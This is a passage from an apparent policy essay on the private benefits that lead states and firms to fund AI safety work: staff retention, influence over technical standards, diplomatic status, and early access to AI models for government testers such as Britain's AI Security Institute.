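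Anthropic's lead over DeepMind in retention is only two points, and DeepMind belongs to one of the world's largest companies. The figures for moves between companies may also partly reflect size, because if they aren't adjusted for headcount, a larger company will lose more people to a smaller one even when its staff are no more eager to leave. SignalFire expected some of this movement because Anthropic was the "hot new startup" and DeepMind had a larger team of long-serving staff.

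More recent data have a similar problem. Fortune (2026) reports figures from the data company Zeki on research and advanced engineering staff. In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 people for each one who left, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. But these ratios depend heavily on growth. Suppose two companies have 1,000 staff each and both lose 50 in a year. If one doubles in size, it hires 1,050 people, or 21 for each departure. If the other grows by 10 per cent, it hires 150, or 3 for each departure. Staff are equally likely to leave either company, yet the ratios are close to those of Anthropic and Meta.

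Pay alone does not explain who stays. In 2025 Meta made very large offers to selected researchers at rival companies. According to OODA Loop, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to match them because that would be unfair to equally talented colleagues whom Meta had not approached, and he said employees were staying anyway. A chief executive has an incentive to say this, but the retention figures are consistent with it.

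Shares in the company are a strong rival explanation. Anthropic's value has risen so much since the beginning of 2023 that an early employee with shares could become rich by staying. Most of that rise came after the period covered by SignalFire's retention figures, but employees may have hoped for it. A company could also use shares instead of safety work to keep staff. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reports that OpenAI tried to fend off recruiters by offering more stock than its competitors and letting new employees take ownership of it sooner. Anthropic also offers access to advanced models, a lot of computing power and well-known colleagues, which would attract even researchers with no interest in safety.

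An experiment could separate these attractions. A company could advertise the same job at several salaries, mention its safety work in only some of the advertisements, and compare who applies. Researchers could also check whether product engineers leave, or demand more money to stay, after a company cuts its safety team. Either response would suggest that they had been accepting lower pay because of the safety work. The existing figures compare whole companies, so they cannot show whether doing more safety work brings a firm more recruits.

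### Recruiting for Britain's institute

Britain's AI Security Institute cannot offer shares in a growing company, and many of its staff turned down far higher pay elsewhere. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with bringing top technical talent into government despite lower salaries. In 2024 the institute asked the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service hiring, for help recruiting people whom many employers wanted, according to the commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026).

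The AI Security Institute offers recruits more than the chance to work on safety. Its 2026 job advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, describes its team as the largest and best-funded in the world working on advanced AI risks, with direct lines to the Prime Minister's office. It also mentions working with leading developers and shaping government action. A recruit could join for the influence or the resources, or because the job will look good to a later employer.

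A worthwhile public mission does not always make up for low pay. City AM's *Public sector pay gap threatens UK cyber resilience* cites a report that Britain's National Crime Agency, whose staff also protect the public from serious harm, struggled to fill posts in its cyber crime unit because of low pay and poor morale. The AI institute may attract staff because it pays more than most of the public sector, or because it offers work that few other employers can. City AM also quotes a cyber security executive who fears that the public sector could become a training school for private companies. The same could happen at the institute, but it does not appear to have published figures on how long its staff stay.

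Staff who give up higher pay mainly make safety work cheaper for the government, which is a reason to fund the institute only if Britain wants the work done anyway. Britain would benefit separately if these people also helped with other government work or later started companies there.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe a cluster of British organisations that test AI or advise on its risks, which has grown up around the institute and the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. They estimate that the cluster contributes 12,500 jobs and more than £1 billion a year to the economy. If the institute were responsible for 6 per cent of that £1 billion, that would match its £60 million budget. But most of these workers would have found other jobs, so the real gain to Britain is smaller. At least one of the companies they name, Faculty AI, is also older than the institute.

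## Whether safety work buys influence over technical standards

If a government develops good ways to test AI before others do, its methods may become part of the standards that companies elsewhere follow. Its own companies would then have less to change. This private benefit could favour small states, because each country has one vote on the main international committee. But writing the standards also takes staff, and large companies can spare far more people for that than a small state can.

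### How a draft becomes a rule

A technical standard is an agreed description of how to do something, such as testing a model for bias. Most are voluntary, but some have legal weight. In the EU, regulators presume that a company complies with the AI Act if it follows a "harmonised" standard, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* explains that companies may legally ignore these standards, but that doing so would be impractical for most of them.

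Drafting often begins with an empty page and a call for contributions, which helps anyone who already has a text to offer, according to Kris Shrishak, who took part for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties. Shrishak adds that companies submit their internal policies because a standard is easier to comply with when it is close to what they already do. Both comments appear in *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying.

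Suppose two testing methods are equally good, and switching from one to the other costs a company $50,000. If a country has 200 companies that already use the first method, getting it into the standard saves them $10 million. The public is equally safe with either method, so the saving is purely a private benefit.

### Votes in the committees

ISO and IEC, the international bodies behind the AI certificate that companies show to buyers, run a joint committee on AI. Under the procedures of ISO/IEC (2026), each member country has one vote, so Singapore's counts as much as that of the United States, whose economy is more than fifty times larger. A new project needs the support of two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and in a committee of this size at least five of them must also supply experts. The country proposing the project nominates its leader and should try to provide a first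 draft. According to ISO, a standard passes the final vote if two-thirds of the participating members support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against, so nine countries could block it if 35 voted.

Two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, share the committee that is writing standards for the AI Act. Their own voting rules give small countries less influence. Under the rules in CEN-CENELEC (2026), CEN approves a standard if 55 per cent of the votes are in favour and the countries in favour have at least 65 per cent of the voting members' combined population. CENELEC requires a simple majority of votes and 71 per cent of a weighted vote. The table compares Germany with Malta, which has about 574,000 people.

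| Voting rule | Germany | Malta | Malta's weight per resident compared with Germany's |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC: one vote per country | 1 | 1 | 145 times |
| CENELEC: weighted votes | 29 | 3 | 15 times |
| CEN: share of population | 13.29% | 0.09% | The same |

Small countries keep some power in CEN because a standard also needs the support of 55 per cent of the countries. For standards that the EU has requested, the 29 members from the European Economic Area have the final say. If all of them voted, the 14 smallest could block a standard together, although they have only 9 per cent of the population. Germany, France and Austria could also block it together. A country that can help block a standard can demand changes, but it depends on others to write the text.

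### Who does the writing

Small countries hold some of the posts in the ISO/IEC committee. Of the 17 posts listed by its parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), the United States and Japan held three each, Ireland and Britain two each, and seven other countries, including Switzerland and South Africa, one each. Ireland therefore had about 13 times as many posts per resident as Britain. Singapore had none. The editors who keep the drafts up to date came from larger countries. Of the 11 documents whose editors the committee reappointed in October 2020, editors from Britain were responsible for four, those from Germany and France for two each, and those from India, Japan and China for one each.

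A post gives its holder some control over the discussion, but ISO/IEC requires officers to set national interests aside. Nationality can also be misleading. The ISO/IEC committee's chair comes from the American standards body but, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, was a vice president of Huawei's research arm. A Microsoft employee led Ireland's delegation to the European committee, and Microsoft staff regularly led at least two others. The head of a delegation must present the position its national members agreed on, but those members often include the same multinationals. One expert recalled that people from seven countries who voiced very similar opinions turned out to have the same line manager. A small state's vote may therefore be more useful to a large foreign company than to the state.

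Neither European body publishes a list of committee members, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public sources. It found 143 people who said they took part in the European AI committee. Of these, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55 per cent. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees on the committee, and Amazon had two, while most European companies had one.

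The count is incomplete. The European Commission put the number of experts at more than 200, and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) puts it at over 300, from more than 20 countries. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect a bias, but company employees and consultants may be keener than others to advertise this work on LinkedIn. The EU's Ombudsman opened an inquiry after the group complained about secrecy, and the Commission has replied.

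Membership lists from national committees show a similar pattern. Industry supplied more than half the members in France, Britain and the Netherlands, and only two of the 89 British members came from civil society. These lists probably understate the advantage of large companies, because many members rarely take part. An officer on one national committee said that about 20 people followed the work and at most five wrote the standards.

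People closer to industry, as well as campaigners, see an imbalance. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *Making digital regulation work*, report unequal participation and influence in standards committees, and warn that compliance costs could keep start-ups out of the market. Kilian runs an AI testing company and sits on the board of the German AI Association.

### Singapore and AI Verify

Singapore has been open about wanting influence over AI standards. The AI Verify Foundation describes its launch as a way "to shape the future of international AI standards". AI Verify is a testing framework and software toolkit that helps companies show how their AI systems behave. It comes from IMDA, the government agency for media and digital technology.

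In October 2023 IMDA and America's NIST published a "crosswalk" between AI Verify and NIST's framework for managing AI risks. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore's AI Verify Testing Framework* describes it as a guide to using one framework to meet the other's criteria. It was the first such mapping either government had completed with another, according to MDDI's *Singapore and the US to Deepen Cooperation In AI*. NIST (2025) published a second crosswalk, for generative AI, in May.

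IMDA presents the first mapping as a step towards reducing what companies spend on meeting several sets of requirements. Such savings could matter more to Singapore than to the United States. If 100 companies from each country sell in the other and each saves the same amount, Singapore's total saving is over fifty times as large a share of its economy as the United States' saving is of its own.

The mappings are weaker evidence of influence over American guidance, because a crosswalk compares two frameworks without requiring either side to change its own. Singapore's framework is also not the only one included, since NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* has mappings to ISO/IEC standards.

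Singapore's proposal for an international standard on testing generative AI is a better example of a contribution that could bring influence. It covers benchmarking and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. IMDA and EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) explains that the proposal builds on AI Verify and a Singaporean starter kit for testing applications. Singapore also hosted the ISO/IEC committee's meeting that April, which was due to draw more than 35 national bodies and over 250 experts.

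The proposal may not succeed. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Singapore Puts Forward New International Standard of Testing for Generative AI Systems* describes it as a technical specification in development, so other countries can still rewrite it. ISO/IEC also cancels projects that take more than three years to reach the approval stage, though it can grant one extension of up to a year.

Singapore is also trying to turn its testing expertise into business. In June 2026 it announced a plan to help assurance earned in one market gain acceptance in others (Tan, 2026, *Singapore announces new road map to improve standards and conformance capabilities, partnerships*). In October it launched a starter kit for testing AI agents (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*). AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) reports an accreditation scheme for AI testing firms.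 If foreign buyers came to trust that accreditation, Singaporean testers could sell their services abroad.

### Britain's free testing software

A tool can become a standard through wide use, without a vote. Britain's AI Security Institute gives away Inspect, its software for testing AI models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States. They think it could become the industry standard, which would give the institute lasting influence over how others test. British firms could hire people trained on Inspect and work with the team that develops it.

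The possible gain is large. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite a British government estimate that the country's AI assurance industry, which checks AI systems for others, could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030 with the right policies. If a tenth of that were a net gain to Britain, the institute would need to produce only 3 per cent of the gain to cover its £60 million budget. But the £20 billion is a projection, and nobody seems to have measured how much business Inspect has brought to British firms.

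Giving Inspect away helps it spread but makes the benefit harder to keep in Britain. An American testing company can download the software and train its own staff, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri expect Inspect to lower costs for new firms generally. British companies would keep only the advantage of being close to its developers. That advantage could justify paying programmers to maintain Inspect, but it is a weaker reason to test more models or fund more research.

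### Small firms and the EU's code of practice

The AI Act uses a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, because standards take longer to write. Companies can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. Corporate Europe Observatory, writing before the code was finished, reported that the Commission had received 430 submissions and that almost 1,000 organisations and individuals had expressed interest. Providers of general-purpose models also had their own workshops with the chairs, which other participants could not attend.

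In principle, this arrangement gave a small model developer access that a much larger company without a model did not have. But the developer was invited because it provided a model, whether or not it did much safety work. Most providers were large American companies, and Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* argues that Big Tech weakened the rules on advanced AI. There seems to be no study of which changes small developers asked for and got, so the code offers little evidence that safety work brings them influence.

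Small firms can give input on European standards without doing any safety research. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) notes that during a public enquiry anyone in a member country can comment on a draft, even without belonging to a national standards body. An association for small businesses can also take part in the committees, though it has no vote.

### When a big market writes its own rules

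A country or company that shapes an international standard can still lose out if a large market requires something different. Large American companies wanted the EU to use ISO/IEC 42001, the standard behind the AI certificate, for its own rules on quality management. A Microsoft employee had edited the standard. European experts objected that it covers an organisation's processes, whereas the AI Act regulates products. The Commission also pointed out that the standard covers risks to the organisation, while the Act covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The committee agreed to go through the standard line by line and depart from it where necessary. The dispute delayed the work by more than a year.

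The EU could do the same to a standard based on Singapore's methods. Singapore has no comparable way to make foreign companies follow its rules, because few of them would lose much by leaving its market.

International drafts still have a good chance of being useful to European committees. By the end of 2023, 35 per cent of CEN's standards and 81 per cent of CENELEC's were direct adoptions of international ones. More than a third of the AI standards the European committee was developing were very similar to ISO/IEC texts. A small state's early draft can therefore reach a much larger market, as long as it suits that market's laws.

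### Could influence reverse the burden?

Influence over standards is only partly exclusive. Anyone can follow a published standard, so the contributor keeps only a head start and a text that suits its companies. In the example with 200 companies, the $10 million saving comes only once, because switching methods is a one-time expense. That saving equals about 16 months of Singapore's estimated institute budget. Savings from mutual recognition last longer, since companies keep releasing new products that need testing. If 370 exporters each saved $20,000 a year, their combined savings would match the institute's annual budget.

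The benefit also depends on the contributor's own effort, mainly on early work that others can use. A good first draft of a standard may bring far more influence than a tenth safety report. Standards that businesses want are also likely to bring more private benefit than research on catastrophic risk. Singapore's proposal, for instance, aims to help organisations adopt generative AI more reliably.

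Equal votes alone do not give small states a larger benefit relative to their size. Even if Singapore and the United States have the same chance of getting their preferred text adopted, the United States gains more from adoption because it has many more companies that already use the method and would save money. If the number of such companies is proportional to the size of the economy, so is the expected private benefit, and it cannot reverse which states bear a disproportionate share of the burden.

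Easier access to foreign markets could do more, because a small economy usually depends more on trade. But Singapore's gains from accepted tests would have to cover most of what it spends on safety. That is possible with a budget of about $7 million. However, Singapore's main proposal is still a draft, and there are no published figures for the savings. On present evidence, influence over standards probably weakens the exploitation prediction for trading states such as Singapore, and could reverse it only if other countries widely accepted their tests.

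Among companies, large ones probably benefit more. A small firm with revenue of $50 million that pays one expert $200,000 a year to follow the committees spends 0.4 per cent of its revenue. A company with revenue of $200 billion could pay seven such experts for 0.0007 per cent. A favourable clause is also worth more to the company with more sales. Either company can use its committee seats to argue for weaker rules, so its influence need not come from safety work.

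## Whether safety work brings diplomatic status and access to models

A small state may also contribute because it wants a powerful country to think well of it. Denmark and Norway sent forces to American-led wars in the Balkans, Afghanistan, Iraq and Libya, though neither faced a direct threat. Jakobsen, Ringsmose and Saxi (2018), in *Prestige-seeking small states*, conclude that wanting prestige in Washington played a major part in these decisions. Both governments expected that prestige to bring access, influence and American support later. A small state could host an AI summit or test AI models for similar reasons, and early access to new models would be a more concrete reward.

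### What Denmark and Norway wanted

Jakobsen and colleagues reached their conclusion partly by elimination. The two countries depended little on American protection at the time, so fear of losing it does not easily explain why they fought. The researchers also drew on decision-makers' statements in memoirs, interviews, parliamentary debates and defence plans. Their sources include *A Good Ally*, the report of a Norwegian government commission on Afghanistan.

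Former ministers may remember their decisions as shrewder than they were, and some denied any such calculation. In 2012 a Danish magazine asked Villy Søvndal, then foreign minister, whether Denmark should consider its own interests when choosing its wars. He said no, which sounds more like conviction than calculation. Norway also had a practical reason to want American goodwill, since its 2016 defence plan relied heavily on allied reinforcements.

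Norway sent a company of soldiers to Iraq under a UN mandate to stabilise the country, so they were formally not part of the occupation. In practice they served in the British-led force, and the US and British governments counted Norway as a member of their coalition. Such ambiguity can let a government earn credit abroad for something it describes differently at home.

Most of the documented returns are attention. In October 2011, the year in which Norwegian aircraft bombed Libya, President Obama received Norway's prime minister, Jens Stoltenberg, at the White House. In 2016 the American defence secretary publicly welcomed Norway's larger role against Islamic State. Denmark also won praise, but praise is easy to give. Jakobsen and colleagues cite a 2012 news report that Obama had used the same cliché with two successive Danish prime ministers. None of this shows that either country got American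 support it would otherwise have lacked. The political scientist Jonathan Mercer goes further and calls international prestige an illusion.

Some of the reward may go to politicians personally. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, who took Denmark into the Iraq war, and Stoltenberg both later led NATO. Their records as reliable allies presumably helped, along with much else. A private benefit for a prime minister can still lead the state to contribute, but the taxpayers who pay for the contribution get no share of that benefit.

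*Show them the flag* (2019) traces how Belgium joined the coalition against Islamic State and finds that status was a motive, as it was in Scandinavia. *Looking beyond Great Power Prestige* (2022) notes that small states also pursue other national aims in military deployments.

Status may help explain Denmark's aid to Ukraine, which was the largest relative to GDP among the donors compared earlier. Jakobsen (2026), in *Military activism in pursuit of security and status*, argues that Denmark gave so much to restore its "battered status" in NATO and to make itself safer. Denmark had earlier become one of NATO's frontrunners by sending disproportionately large forces to international operations. If it had to restore that status by 2022, those contributions had not secured it permanently. Because the aid also served Denmark's security, it cannot show how much Denmark valued status alone.

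### Why a modest contribution can stand out

A small state can stand out without spending much if observers judge its contribution by what they expect from a country of its size. Suppose a foreign leader will host any prime minister whose country spends at least $20 on AI safety for every million dollars of GDP. A country with a GDP of $500 billion qualifies by spending $10 million, while one with a GDP of $5 trillion must spend $100 million. If the visit is worth $15 million to each, only the smaller country will spend enough to qualify. The larger one would do so as readily only if the visit were worth ten times as much to it.

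The United States, as the largest power, also has less use for this kind of status, because the status is prestige with its own government. By the reversal condition, a small actor is then certain to carry the heavier burden if it would spend as much for status alone as the total it would want everyone to spend for the public benefit. This condition is hard to meet when the public benefit matters a great deal to the small state, but easy to meet in a distant war whose outcome hardly affects it. Status should therefore explain the most about a small state's contribution when the state has little other reason to contribute.

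Governments that want status also direct money towards things that others notice. Denmark sent large contingents abroad in the 2010s while its defence budget stayed well below 2 per cent of GDP. By analogy, a government might host a summit and test famous models but leave less visible work, such as collecting incident reports, to others.

### What summits and the network have brought

Britain hosted the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea hosted the next in 2024, followed by France in 2025 and India in 2026. Nobody seems to have measured any host's standing before and after its summit, so the evidence is limited to what visibly followed each one.

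Britain is the clearest example of a country gaining status through safety work. Its institute grew out of the Bletchley summit, and CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* describes it as "out ahead" of the others. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar bodies in ten other countries, some of which Britain helped set up. After the institute tested Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026, Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, told reporters that many countries were "extremely interested" in learning from it, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Kendall had every reason to praise her own government's institute, but other countries have imitated it.

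The other hosts' gains are harder to connect to safety. Governments agreed at the Seoul summit to launch the network of institutes, and the network met in Seoul two years later. President Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI on the eve of the Paris summit. But people who finance data centres had little reason to care about France's safety record, and a country can also gain this kind of benefit by hosting a trade fair.

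Britain has been more successful at keeping its diplomatic role than at keeping the focus on safety. The Bletchley meeting was called a "safety" summit, but the Paris organisers chose "action" and the Indian organisers chose "impact", and the network later dropped "safety" from its name. Britain now coordinates the network, helping to arrange its work and publishing accounts of it, which keeps the British institute visible. There is no sign yet that this has changed what the United States or China does.

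Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that other middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate and that Britain should help them do so. If that is right, there is demand for a coordinator, and only one country at a time can get most of the credit for coordinating. This is a reason for Britain to seek the role, but it does not show that Britain has gained from holding it. Britain would also struggle to keep the results of coordination to itself. If it persuaded Washington to let developers share new models with all allied institutes, Canada's institute would benefit without having lobbied for it. Coordination would therefore produce both a private benefit for Britain (prestige) and a club good shared by the allies (access to models).

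Britain's next major diplomatic platform is the 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of leading economies. The presidency rotates among members, so Britain's safety work did not earn it. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has promised to use it to pursue common international safety standards. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) supports using the presidency to seek guardrails against losing control of AI, but warns that Britain needs the backing of the United States and China. President Trump prefers to let American developers largely police themselves. Britain's reputation may get it a hearing in Washington on this, as Danish troops did for Denmark, without changing American policy.

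### Who sees models before release

Access to unreleased models is easier to observe than status. Britain's institute has tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind before their public release. It cannot legally compel developers to give it access and depends on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri stress.

Developers have some reason to cooperate. The institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, which the companies could then fix. CEPA adds that government institutes hold national security information that the companies lack. A tester who knows what foreign hackers are attempting can design better tests. This information comes more from a country's intelligence agencies than from its safety budget, so a small state may not be able to acquire it by hiring a few more testers.

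During 2026 the American government took more control over who had access to the models. A June executive order set up a voluntary preview for American officials before any other "trusted partner", according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier* by RUSI, a British defence think tank. Ten days later Washington imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. British users lost both models for three weeks, according to British Progress' *The new AI taskforce should have one mission*. Anthropic also withdrew them from Americans, so Britain fared no worse than anyone else.

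In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) described a shift of power from developers to the government, a claim that came from two unnamed people who spoke to CNBC. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), which reproduces the CNBC report, also includes a White House official's denial that the White House approves companies' releases.

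The clearest test came on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until American agencies had reviewed them. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) says the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners saw the models. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes this explanation: "Because they're American companies". Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, notes that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

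Britain regained access after 17 days. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for this privately, according to a Telegraph account relayed in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (Straits Times, 2026) described the change as a sign that the Trump administration was softening towards international safety work.

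Britain's testers were as skilled on 25 September as they had been a week earlier, and the British market was the same size, but Washington's position had changed. Neither skill nor market size was enough to keep access when the American government objected. Skill may still be necessary, since a developer gains little by showing a model to people who cannot find its faults. The most natural reading is that skill makes developers willing to share, and political ties determine whether they are allowed to. Britain's lobbying worked, but Britain is also a close American intelligence partner, and a country with equally good testers and weaker ties might have waited longer.

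The United States and Britain are the clearest cases of safety institutes getting access to models before release. It is uncertain how much the institutes of Canada, Japan and Singapore saw before release in 2026. Such countries have reason to want early access, since leaps in AI models are making middle powers anxious about their cybersecurity, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026). The EU would be the best test of whether market size affects access, because companies would lose far more by leaving its market than Britain's. There seems to be no published comparison of what the EU's AI Office and the British institute see before release.

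Britain may stop relying on goodwill for access to models. In October the government proposed a new clause for a cyber security bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reports that the clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. If Parliament passes it and companies comply, Britain will have a legal right to access even if its institute is mediocre, so access will be a weaker reason to do good safety work. The law would also be of limited use against an American order that forbids a company to share its model.

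Among companies, early access has tended to go to large ones. Anthropic gave its first Mythos model to a few partners, and OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak. According to the CNBC report, the organisations the two developers chose for their most powerful models often included major business customers. A small firm that spent little on software had less to offer the developers, even if its safety record was excellent.

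### What an early look is worth

When the British institute tested Mythos in April, it found that the model could exploit security weaknesses. A government that learns this early can warn hospitals and banks before attackers have similar tools. Suppose a major cyber attack would cost Britain £2 billion. If early warnings lowered the annual chance of one by three percentage points, they would be worth £60 million a year, the institute's whole annual budget. The numbers are invented, but they show that access could be worth the institute's cost even if it prevented few attacks.

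Early access to models probably benefits large countries more, because the value of a warning grows with the economy while the cost of testing is largely fixed. A country with ten times as many hospitals and banks has roughly ten times as much to protect, but it does not need ten times as many people to test one model. Early access could therefore justify the cost of an institute more easily in Britain than in Singapore, and most easily in the United States.

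Testers also need access to contribute at all, so a drop in safety work after a government lost access would be hard to interpret. The government might have done less because it had lost its reward, or because its testers had less to test.

The budget is better evidence of ministers' motives than the amount of testing, since they can keep paying staff who are waiting for a model. Britain did not cut the budget, and the government announced an additional £120 million for the institute in the month that access returned. But the interruption lasted only 17 days, too short a time to infer much about motives, and ministers may have wanted to make the institute harder to exclude next time. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) instead takes the June controls as evidence that Washington can withdraw American models from service,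 which threatens any British infrastructure that comes to depend on them. Spending on independence from American models could compete with spending on testing them.

### The biosecurity laboratory

Thirteen days after access returned, Britain announced a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) sets out the following contributions.

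| Contributor | What it is to provide |
|---|---|
| British government | £100 million |
| OpenAI | £100 million in computing and model credits, with trusted access to its most capable relevant models |
| Anthropic | Up to £100 million in model credits, trusted access and technical support |
| Google DeepMind | Research collaboration; it "will look to" provide trusted access |
| Basecamp Research, a British company | Access to its biological AI models, and expertise |

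Stan (2026) points out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that none of the companies' £200 million is cash. Credits probably cost the companies much less than their stated value, as with Nvidia's offer of computing. If the credits are worth half their stated value to the laboratory, Britain gets £1 of support for each £1 it spends, in addition to the access. "Trusted access" need not include access to models before release.

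It is unclear how much Britain's earlier safety work helped earn this support. The government compares the laboratory to the AI Security Institute in its independence and its plans to recruit leading researchers, which suggests that the institute served as a model. But the government does not explain why the companies agreed. They may value the institute's record, Britain's life sciences industry, or the prospect of a prominent new user for their models. Their offers also accompany £100 million of new public money, so they look more like a partner's contribution to a joint project than a reward for past testing.

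The British government openly seeks status through the laboratory. It calls the laboratory the first organisation of its kind and intends it to make Britain the world leader in AI-enabled biosecurity. The government also expects the work to help other countries respond faster to outbreaks. The laboratory is therefore a good example of a joint product, though much of its benefit is protection for people in Britain.

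### Imitators

A country gains status by being first to set up an AI safety institute, but each new institute makes the existing ones a little less remarkable. According to CEPA, Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have all set up institutes since Britain did.

Economists often model such a contest by assuming that each contestant's chance of winning a prize equals its share of everyone's spending. Suppose recognition as the world's leading AI tester is worth $100 million to every country, ignoring the public benefit. Two rivals would each spend $25 million and expect a net gain of $25 million. Ten rivals would each spend $9 million and expect a net gain of only $1 million. Imitators take away almost all of each country's net gain, but total spending rises from $50 million to $90 million.

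This example assumes that all countries value the prize equally, so they all spend the same amount and the smallest carry the heaviest burdens. When two rivals value the prize differently, each spends in proportion to how much it values the prize. If that value were proportional to GDP, their burdens would be equal.

The additional spending may not buy much safety. CEPA warns that if every government develops its own standards, companies will face overlapping and confusing tests. Ten institutes that compete to test the same famous model may find many of the same faults.

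### How the two benefits do on the four tests

The four tests for a private benefit give different results for status and for access.

| Test | Status | Early access to models |
|---|---|---|
| Goes only to contributors | Mostly, but imitators dilute it | Yes, where developers and Washington choose who gets it |
| Depends on the actor's own effort | Yes, for work that others notice | Partly, because politics can override testing skill |
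| Grows less than proportionally with size | Probably | Probably not |
| Large compared with the cost | Plausible for small institutes | Plausible for Britain |

Access does better on the first test but worse on the third, which matters most for a reversal. It gives a government good reason to have an institute, but doesn't explain well why a small country would carry a heavier burden than a large one. Like a seat in the network of institutes, access may also stop growing once a country has enough testers to qualify for it.

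The evidence that status is a large enough benefit to motivate spending comes mostly from war. Denmark has given Ukraine military aid worth 2.75 per cent of its GDP, or roughly $12 billion. If even a thousandth of that was for status, Denmark spent about $12 million on it, more than the annual budget of Canada's or Australia's institute. A government that values its reputation in AI a fraction as much could run a small institute for that reason alone. But Denmark was seeking status with allies that had promised to defend it, and no AI power has made a comparable promise to the countries that test its models.
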